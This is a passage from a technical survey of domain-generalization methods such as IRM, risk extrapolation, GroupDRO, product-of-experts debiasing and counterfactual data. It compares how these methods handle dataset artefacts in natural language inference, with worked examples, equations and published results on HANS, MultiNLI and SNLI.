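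*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* raised a different doubt, about whether earlier comparisons had been fair to ERM. It introduced DomainBed, a common framework for testing such methods, mainly on images, and found that ERM matched or beat its competitors when it was tuned as carefully as they were. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, wrote the paper.

Later results support this for some data and limit it for others. IRM also did worse than ERM in Yang and colleagues' comparison on MultiNLI. But the gains on reversed biographies are much too large to come from careless tuning of ERM. These results are compatible because the biographies had environments designed to expose one strong artefact. It is uncertain whether success in such controlled tests carries over to natural shifts. Wang and colleagues cite evidence from image recognition that robustness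 to artificial shifts may bring little or no benefit under natural ones, and call for more research on this question in language.

### Choosing settings without out-of-distribution data

Whether IRM or ERM performs better also depends on how researchers choose the settings. IRM adds a penalty weight and a warm-up length, and it is more sensitive to when training stops. Researchers usually hold back some training data and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on it, which rewards the use of artefacts. In all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' main experiments, ERM was more accurate on data like the training data, but IRM was more accurate on the reversed data. Choosing between the methods by held-back accuracy would therefore have favoured ERM every time. In the punctuation experiment, ERM averaged 76.5% on held-back data from the training environments and IRM averaged 59.9%.

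Many of the favourable results for IRM therefore come from settings chosen with the help of out-of-distribution data:

- For Colored MNIST, *Fishr* (2021) traces the original settings to a random search over 50 trials, which arrived at a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps.
- Choe and colleagues tried 50 combinations and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over three test sets, one of them reversed.
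- Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ for their main experiments by its accuracy on reversed data.

When training stops can matter as much as the penalty. *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) reports that IRM's test accuracy on Colored MNIST rises early in training and falls later. Someone with data from only the training environments would not know when to stop.

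Adragna and colleagues also used reversed data to choose settings. They followed a strategy from DomainBed that restricts the number of settings in advance, to limit how much information about the test can leak into the choice. For ERM, they had to exclude settings with clear overfitting. A badly overfitted ERM model does no better than chance on reversed data, but its score of 50% is still higher than that of a model that has learned the artefact. Selecting on reversed data alone would therefore have favoured the overfitted model.

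Access to reversed data does not explain all of IRM's success. In the penalty search on film genres, with words generated from the labels and a fifth of the labels flipped, IRM scored between 68.5% and 74.1% for every $\lambda$ from 50 to 125, while ERM scored 14.9%, so any of these values would have been a good choice. But Grunenwald and colleagues used $\lambda = 1{,}000$ for the biographies, and on the actor reviews IRM matched or exceeded ERM's overall accuracy only when $\lambda$ was 10 or 25. A user with a new task would not know which of these scales to try. Dranker and colleagues were closer to that user's position because they selected their models without reversed data.

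Holding out a whole environment is a partial solution. Suppose an artefact is right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in three environments, and a stable feature is right 75% of the time in each. A model that follows the artefact has the higher average accuracy, 80% against 75%, but the lower accuracy in its worst environment, 70% against 75%. Choosing the model by worst-environment accuracy would work here, but only because the artefact is less accurate than the stable feature in one environment. With just the 80% and 90% environments, the model that follows the artefact would score higher on both measures.

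Users who know the artefact can make their own misleading examples, as in the actor reviews, and use them to choose the penalty. They still have to decide how common such examples will be. On reviews with one of the two names, IRM with $\lambda = 100$ is more accurate than ERM only if the name matches the verdict less than about 40% of the time. On reviews with neither name, IRM is 4.3 points less accurate.

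## Related methods and how they compare

IRM uses differences between environments and treats a feature as stable if the same classifier on that feature is best in every environment. Other methods use the same environments but define stability differently. A third group needs no environments and relies on a model that uses only artefacts, on the mistakes of a first model, or on newly written pairs.

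### Risk extrapolation: equal losses

Risk extrapolation (REx) looks for a model whose loss is the same in every training environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) proposes two versions. V-REx adds the variance of the losses to the ordinary objective:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\,\text{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)$$

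MM-REx minimises the worst weighted sum of the losses, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative:

$$\min_f \; \max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R^e(f)$$

Negative weights simulate environments outside the range of the training data. In the two-feature NLI example, the artefact agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A fixed model's loss is linear in this percentage, so twice the first loss minus the second gives the loss at 70% agreement, and eight times the first minus seven times the second gives the loss at 10%.

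| Predictor | Loss at 80% | Loss at 90% | Extrapolated loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact only | 0.509 | 0.336 | 1.724 |
| Both features (ERM) | 0.423 | 0.286 | 1.381 |
| Stable feature only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The V-REx objective is lower for the stable predictor than for the ERM predictor once $\beta$ exceeds about 89. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 66.1% for MM-REx. All three used the settings from the original IRM experiment, which had the advantage of being tuned with test data.

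REx also helps when the mix of inputs differs between environments, a difference IRM does not account for. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the classes, the digits or the shades of colour were unevenly distributed. At some strong imbalances, IRM did no better than chance with any of 340 random settings, while V-REx did better than chance with only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of them in the three versions, respectively.

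Equal losses and equal classifiers can select different predictors. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) demonstrates this with the regression in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. If the noise terms $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ have variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the squared error of the predictor $\beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2$ is

$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2\,\sigma_1^2 + (\beta_2-1)^2\,\sigma_Y^2 + \beta_2^2\,\sigma_2^2$$

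In the version used to introduce IRM, the first two variances are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other, while the third is always 1. The error is equal in both environments only if the first two terms are zero, which requires $\beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0$. REx therefore selects the effect $X_2$, whereas IRM selects the cause $X_1$. The last two columns show the errors after two possible changes to the first environment.

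| Method | Variable used | Training errors | $X_2$ is always zero | $\sigma_Y^2$ rises to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | $X_1$ | 10 and 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| REx | $X_2$ | 1 and 1 | 20 | 1 |

REx is safer than IRM if $Y$ becomes harder to predict from its cause, but IRM is safer if the link from $Y$ to its effect breaks. The second change is the main concern for NLI, because the negation words that SNLI workers wrote to fit the label are effects of $Y$.

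Unequal label noise is also a problem for REx. The misaligned pairs in SNLI have more disputed labels than the aligned ones, so even an excellent model should have a higher loss in an environment with more misaligned pairs. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish noise from underfitting and may make predictions equally bad in every environment.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation: the worst loss

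Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the loss of the group $g$ on which the model does worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; R^g(f)$$

GroupDRO protects the model against any mixture of the training groups, but it does not test whether a feature is stable. Suppose the groups are the two environments with artefact strengths of 80% and 90%. The first has the higher loss, so GroupDRO fits the model to it, with logits of 1.39 for the artefact and 1.10 for the stable feature. The model still follows the artefact whenever the two disagree, so its accuracy would be only 10% in an environment where the artefact is right on 10% of pairs. On Colored MNIST, this objective reached a test accuracy of 22.3%, not much above ERM's 17.1%.

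The result is very different if aligned and misaligned pairs form separate groups. Relying on the artefact then raises the misaligned group's loss, so a model minimises its worst-case loss by ignoring the artefact. This probably explains why GroupDRO did so well on MultiNLI in *Change is Hard*, where the groups were defined by the label and the presence of a negation.

This success depends on group labels that separate the artefact from the true label. Groups based on negation don't prevent a model from relying on word overlap unless the two coincide. A group with many wrong labels can also dominate training, because its loss stays high whatever the model learns.

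*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* proposes a less extreme objective, minimising a chosen quantile of the losses across environments. At the 90% quantile, for instance, the model's loss should be no higher than the reported loss in nine out of ten environments. NLI experiments commonly use two environments, and estimating such a quantile from two requires a strong assumption about how the losses vary.

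### IRM games

In an IRM game, each environment has its own classifier, and the model uses their average. With $m$ environments, the game looks for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no environment can lower its own loss by changing only its own classifier:

$$w_e \in \arg\min_{\bar w} \; R^e\Big(\tfrac{1}{m}\big(\bar w + \textstyle\sum_{e' \ne e} w_{e'}\big) \circ \Phi\Big) \quad \text{for every } e$$

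A feature counts as stable if the same average suits every environment. If the artefact is the only feature and its strengths are 80% and 90%, the first environment's loss is lowest when the average logit is 1.39, and the second's when it is 2.20. Training keeps lowering the first classifier's weight and raising the second's, because each change moves the average away from the other environment's optimum. If the weights must stay between −5 and 5, the second stops at 5 and the first settles at −2.23. The average is then 1.39, so the game keeps the artefact at the weaker of its two strengths.

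If the artefact is right on 80% of pairs in one environment but only 30% in the other, the second environment's best logit is −0.85. The weights then end at 5 and −5, which average to zero. In this one-feature example, the game removes an artefact only if it predicts opposite labels in the two environments. Crowd workers' habits seldom reverse between natural sources, though researchers can create a reversal by sorting the pairs. The alternating training in *Invariant Language Modeling* is similar to such a game.

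### Matching the features' distributions

Another family of methods requires the representation to have the same distribution in every environment:

$$\min_{w,\Phi} \; \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\, d\big(P(\Phi(X^1)),\, P(\Phi(X^2))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. In one common version, a second network learns to predict the environment from the representation, and the main model learns a representation that makes this prediction harder. CORAL instead matches the averages and covariances of the features across environments.

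These methods treat a feature as stable if its frequency stays the same across environments, regardless of how it relates to the label. In the two-feature example, the labels are balanced and the artefact points to contradiction for half of the pairs in both environments. A representation that contains only the artefact therefore has the same distribution in both, although the artefact's reliability changes from 80% to 90%.

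The requirement can also rule out a perfect model. Suppose contradictions make up a third of the pairs in one environment and half in the other. Matching forces the model to predict contradiction equally often in both, so its error rates in the two environments must add up to at least about 17 percentage points.

One can instead match the distributions separately for each label. This detects the artefact, because the artefact points to contradiction for 80% of the contradictions in one environment and 90% in the other. But in the regression example, this method selects the effect $X_2$, because the distribution of $X_2$ given $Y$ is the same in both environments, whereas the variance of $X_1$ given $Y$ is 5 in one and 10 in the other.

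Despite these weaknesses, matching can still help on ordinary shifts. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* reports average accuracy on five DomainBed image datasets of 64.6% for CORAL, 64.1% for the quantile method, 63.3% for ERM, 61.9% for V-REx and 61.6% for IRM.

### Adding an information bottleneck

IRM can keep an artefact when the stable feature predicts the training labels perfectly. Once the stable feature is known, the artefact adds nothing, so a representation that contains both still has the same best classifier in every environment. Information bottleneck IRM adds a cost for the amount of information in the representation:

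$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big] + \gamma\, H(\Phi)$$

$H$ is this amount, and the variance of the features can be used as a simple substitute for it. Among representations that satisfy the invariance penalty equally well, the method selects the one with the smallest $H$, so it can discard a redundant artefact.

The smallest representation may be the wrong one for NLI. The presence of a negation word can be encoded as a single yes-or-no value, while comparing two sentences requires much more information. If the negation artefact is equally strong in both training environments, the invariance penalty does not penalise it, and the bottleneck favours it over the comparison. The bottleneck may also remove knowledge of rare constructions, which takes up space in the representation but barely lowers the training loss.

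### Two repairs from 2025

Yoshida and Slavakis combined IRM with the extrapolation used in REx. IRMv1 first averages the slopes of the loss over an environment's examples and then squares the average. Their penalty squares each example's slope before averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X^e), Y^e)\big|^2\Big]$$

$J_e$ is a linear function of the data distribution, so one can extrapolate it by giving some environments negative weights. The other version of the method minimises $\sum_e J_e + \gamma\,\text{Var}(J_e)$.

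$J_e$ is never smaller than the original penalty, and it stays above zero for a good predictor when the labels are noisy. For example, the best logit for a stable feature that is right 75% of the time is 1.10. At that logit, the IRMv1 penalty is zero but $J_e$ is 0.226 in each environment. $J_e$ therefore rewards smaller logits as well as invariance. This may help in a network that would otherwise become overconfident, but a large $\lambda$ could shrink the stable feature's logit too.

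The variance version raised average accuracy over four image datasets only slightly, from 68.2% with IRMv1 to 69.3%, and negative weights lowered it to 68.0%. Yoshida and Slavakis say this drop occurs because the environment with the largest penalty changes abruptly, which makes large networks hard to train. On a three-layer network, negative weights worked better than the variance version.

Wang, Lai and Zhong changed the penalty in another way. Their total variation version averages the absolute slopes over the environments before squaring:

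$$\min_\Phi \; \max_\Psi \; \mathbb{E}_e\big[R^e(\Phi)\big] + \lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,|\nabla_w R^e(w\circ\Phi)|\,\big]\Big)^2$$

A small network with parameters $\Psi$ sets the penalty weight. Training adjusts this network to maximise the penalty and the main model to reduce it. The table compares results in the worst test environment, averaged over ten runs. The middle column keeps the squared slopes of ordinary IRM and changes only how training sets the penalty weight.

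| Task | IRM | Learned weight, squared slopes | Learned weight, absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, accuracy | 85.6% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Smiles in photographs, accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| Land cover, accuracy | 64.3% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Income, accuracy | 80.5% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| House prices, squared error | 0.638 | 0.477 | 0.476 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning the penalty weight. The gain on photographs is smaller than the standard deviation of either method, and the comparison does not include ERM.

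The theory gives limited reassurance about training. Since the penalty is never negative, a larger penalty weight always improves the objective of the network that sets it. Wang, Lai and Zhong prove that their algorithm converges if the steps shrink quickly enough, but such steps limit the parameters to a finite total distance, so they must converge whether or not the point they reach solves the problem. Neither 2025 study tested text, where artefacts are more numerous and the differences between environments less clear.

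### Subtracting what an artefact-only model knows

Researchers who already have an artefact-only model can use it without building environments. He, Zha and Wang train the main model on the residual, which is what the artefact-only model leaves unexplained. Other researchers call the same combination a product of experts. If the artefact-only model gives label $k$ a probability of $b_k$ and the main model gives it $m_k$, the combined probability of the correct label $y$ is

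$$p_y = \frac{b_y\, m_y}{\sum_k b_k\, m_k}$$

Training minimises $-\log p_y$ while keeping the artefact-only model fixed. At test time, the main model works alone.

The slope of this loss with respect to the main model's logit for the correct label is $p_y - 1$, whereas in ordinary training it is $m_y - 1$. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the artefact-only model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each. Before the main model has learned anything, it gives each label a probability of one third. Later it gives the correct label 80% and the others 10% each.

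| Pair | $b_y$ | $m_y$ | $p_y$ | Size of the slope | Size in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, start of training | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Entailment, start of training | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Contradiction, later | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Entailment, later | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

At the start of training, the aligned pair contributes less than a sixth of its usual gradient because the artefact already predicts its label. The misaligned pair contributes more than usual, and still does after the main model classifies it correctly.

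In the two-feature example, this produces the stable predictor exactly. ERM's best logit is the sum of 1.73 for the artefact and 1.10 for the stable feature. The artefact-only model supplies the 1.73, so the main model only has to learn the remaining 1.10.

The result depends on the features making independent errors given the label, and on the artefact-only model's confidence matching its accuracy. If the artefact-only model has memorised its training pairs and supplies a logit of 2.94 (95% confidence) for an artefact that is right 85% of the time, the main model compensates by learning a logit of −1.21 for the artefact. This outweighs the 1.10 from the stable feature, so the main model always contradicts the artefact and is right on only 15% of data like the training data.

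*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) lets the main model adjust the artefact's influence by replacing $b_k$ with $b_k^{\,g(x)}$. In the overconfident case, $g = 0.59$ would restore the right strength. However, the model can also set $g$ near zero and return to ordinary training, so a further version adds a term that discourages this.

Like deleting the easy examples, the method can weaken sound knowledge, because the main model receives little training on pairs the artefact-only model already solves.

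### Removing the artefact from the representation

Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis representation alone. The main model learns to predict the label from the pair while making the second classifier fail:

$$\min_{\Phi,w} \; \max_{a} \; R(w\circ\Phi) - \lambda\, R_{\text{hyp}}(a\circ\Phi_{\text{hyp}})$$

Here $\Phi_{\text{hyp}}$ represents the hypothesis and $a$ is the second classifier. The method is easiest to apply to models that encode the two sentences separately. Liu and colleagues therefore applied it to such models, and report that guidance from the telltale phrases they had collected helped. BERT mixes the two sentences from its first layer onwards, so it has no separate hypothesis vector.

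A second classifier that is too weak may miss clues that remain in the representation, so its failure is little evidence that they are gone. A strong one may force the main model to remove all information about negation, which it needs to judge many contradictions. Residual fitting avoids this because it leaves negation in the representation and changes only how much training rewards the model for relying on it alone.

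### Learning from a first model's mistakes

One method trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. It needs neither environments nor a known artefact.

In the pooled two-feature data, a model that follows the artefact gets exactly the misaligned pairs wrong, which are 15% of the total. Giving each of them 5.7 times the normal weight makes the artefact uninformative. With a factor of 20, they account for 78% of the total weight and the artefact becomes a clue to the wrong label. The right factor depends on the artefact's strength, which the user does not know. The method also gives extra weight to wrongly labelled pairs. In the SNLI pairs that Huang and colleagues sorted, giving the misaligned pairs four times the weight would raise the share of disputed labels from about 16% to 21%, if the training labels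 resemble those in the test set.

A method called LfF trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples on which the biased model has a high loss. In Wang, Lai and Zhong's comparison, LfF's worst-environment accuracy was 59.8% on smiles and 75.5% on income, compared with 74.1% and 80.5% for IRM. Only IRM had environment labels, so the difference partly measures the value of that information.

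*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak model in place of the artefact-only model in a product of experts. A weak model has too little capacity to learn much beyond simple rules, so those rules don't have to be identified in advance. The weak model trained on MultiNLI had medium accuracy on ordinary data and, when tested on HANS, relied heavily on word overlap. Training the main model in a product with this weak model significantly improved its accuracy on HANS's non-entailments, with a small loss of accuracy on MultiNLI. Adding the ordinary loss back to the training objective recovered some of the accuracy on MultiNLI but reduced the gain on HANS.

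On a question-answering task, adding the ordinary loss improved results on misleading examples as well. The paper suggests that the weak model had learned more useful information on this task, so removing everything it had learned removed too much. How much to remove therefore depends on what the weak model has learned, which is difficult to check without examples that separate the artefact from the task.

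*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* takes a similar approach, training a smaller model in an ensemble with the main model so that the smaller one learns the simple patterns. It evaluates each trained model on both HANS and MultiNLI's hard pairs, without tuning the settings on HANS. This tests a general correction better than training a separate model for each artefact would.

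### Rewriting the pairs

New data can directly break the link between an artefact and the label. To create a counterfactual pair, someone slightly edits an existing example so that its label changes. If only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with two different labels, and a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can get at most one of the two examples right.

Balancing a large dataset this way is expensive. Huang and colleagues sorted 100,000 SNLI pairs, and it would take 51,000 successful rewrites to make misaligned pairs as common as aligned ones in that set. The 2025 paper on synthesised counterfactuals uses a language model to produce them. This lowers the cost but could introduce new clues, as GPT-4 did when it wrote hypotheses from SNLI's instructions.

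Rewriting premises also leaves other artefacts untouched. If editors usually reverse an entailment by replacing a word in the premise, they reduce the overlap between the premise and hypothesis, which may strengthen the link between low overlap and non-entailment. Adding HANS-like examples to MultiNLI had a similar side effect on BERT's handling of passive sentences.

### Published results on HANS and on hard pairs

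The next table compares results for BERT on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. The overall figures from McCoy and colleagues are averages of the scores for HANS's six parts.

| Method | Study | HANS | MultiNLI | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | McCoy and colleagues | 55% | 84% | All of MultiNLI |
| Product of experts | *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* | 67.9% | 83.0% | MultiNLI, with entailment and non-entailment weighted equally |
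| Adjustable artefact strength | *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* | 64.0% | 84.3% | Same |
| Adjustable strength with added term | *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* | 66.2% | 84.0% | Same |
| ERM | Dranker and colleagues | 50.8% | – | 245,000 pairs, two labels, strengthened artefact |
| IRM | Dranker and colleagues | 50.3% | – | Same |
| Added HANS-like examples | McCoy and colleagues | 100% | 84.4% | MultiNLI and 30,000 pairs from HANS's templates |

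The 13-point gap between ordinary training and the product of experts overstates the method's benefit. The second study weighted the labels differently, which alone can make a model less likely to predict "entailment", and its results varied widely between runs. For a recurrent network, where the study reports the gain directly, the product of experts improved HANS accuracy by only about three points. The 100% score is not comparable with the others because that model was trained on the test's own templates.

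In the second study, the versions with higher HANS scores have lower MultiNLI scores. Switching from adjustable strength to the plain product of experts raises the HANS score by 3.9 points and lowers the MultiNLI score by 1.3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many misleading pairs the model will be given.

Studies that report results on hard pairs differ even more in the data they use and how they define "hard", so each row of the next table gives the change relative to ordinary training within a single study.

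| Method | Model and training data | Hard pairs | Change on hard pairs | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | BERT, 305,000 SNLI pairs | Misaligned | +2.5 | −6.0 on aligned pairs |
| IRM | DistilBERT, 100,000 SNLI pairs | Misaligned | +4.3 | −2.4 on aligned pairs |
| IRM | BERT, 206,000 MultiNLI pairs | Worst of six groups | −3.2 | −3.1 on average |
| GroupDRO | BERT, 206,000 MultiNLI pairs | Worst of six groups | +9.2 | +0.2 on average |
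| Deleting pairs with telltale phrases | ESIM, SNLI | Misleading phrases | +2.7 | −1.4 on the full test set |
| Deleting pairs with telltale phrases | DAM, SNLI | Misleading phrases | +0.5 | −1.2 on the full test set |

The MultiNLI rows are the fairest comparison because IRM and GroupDRO had the same model, data and tuning budget. However, both studies that found gains for IRM built environments that differed in the artefact's strength, whereas the MultiNLI comparison used groups better suited to GroupDRO. The deletion results come from Liu and colleagues, who used a threshold of 80%, and no other method in the table used their hard pairs.

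A stronger pretrained model can help more than any of the deletions. In the same study, with ordinary training on SNLI, accuracy on the hard pairs was 68.2% for ESIM, 71.2% for BERT and 75.8% for RoBERTa. Accuracy on the full test set also rose, from 87.6% for ESIM to 90.5% for BERT and 91.7% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa still scored 23 points higher on easy pairs, at 98.9%, than on hard ones.

Gains tend to be largest for the artefact a method targets, as He, Zha and Wang found for residual fitting on HANS. Weak models offer wider coverage because they can learn several artefacts at once, but only simple ones.
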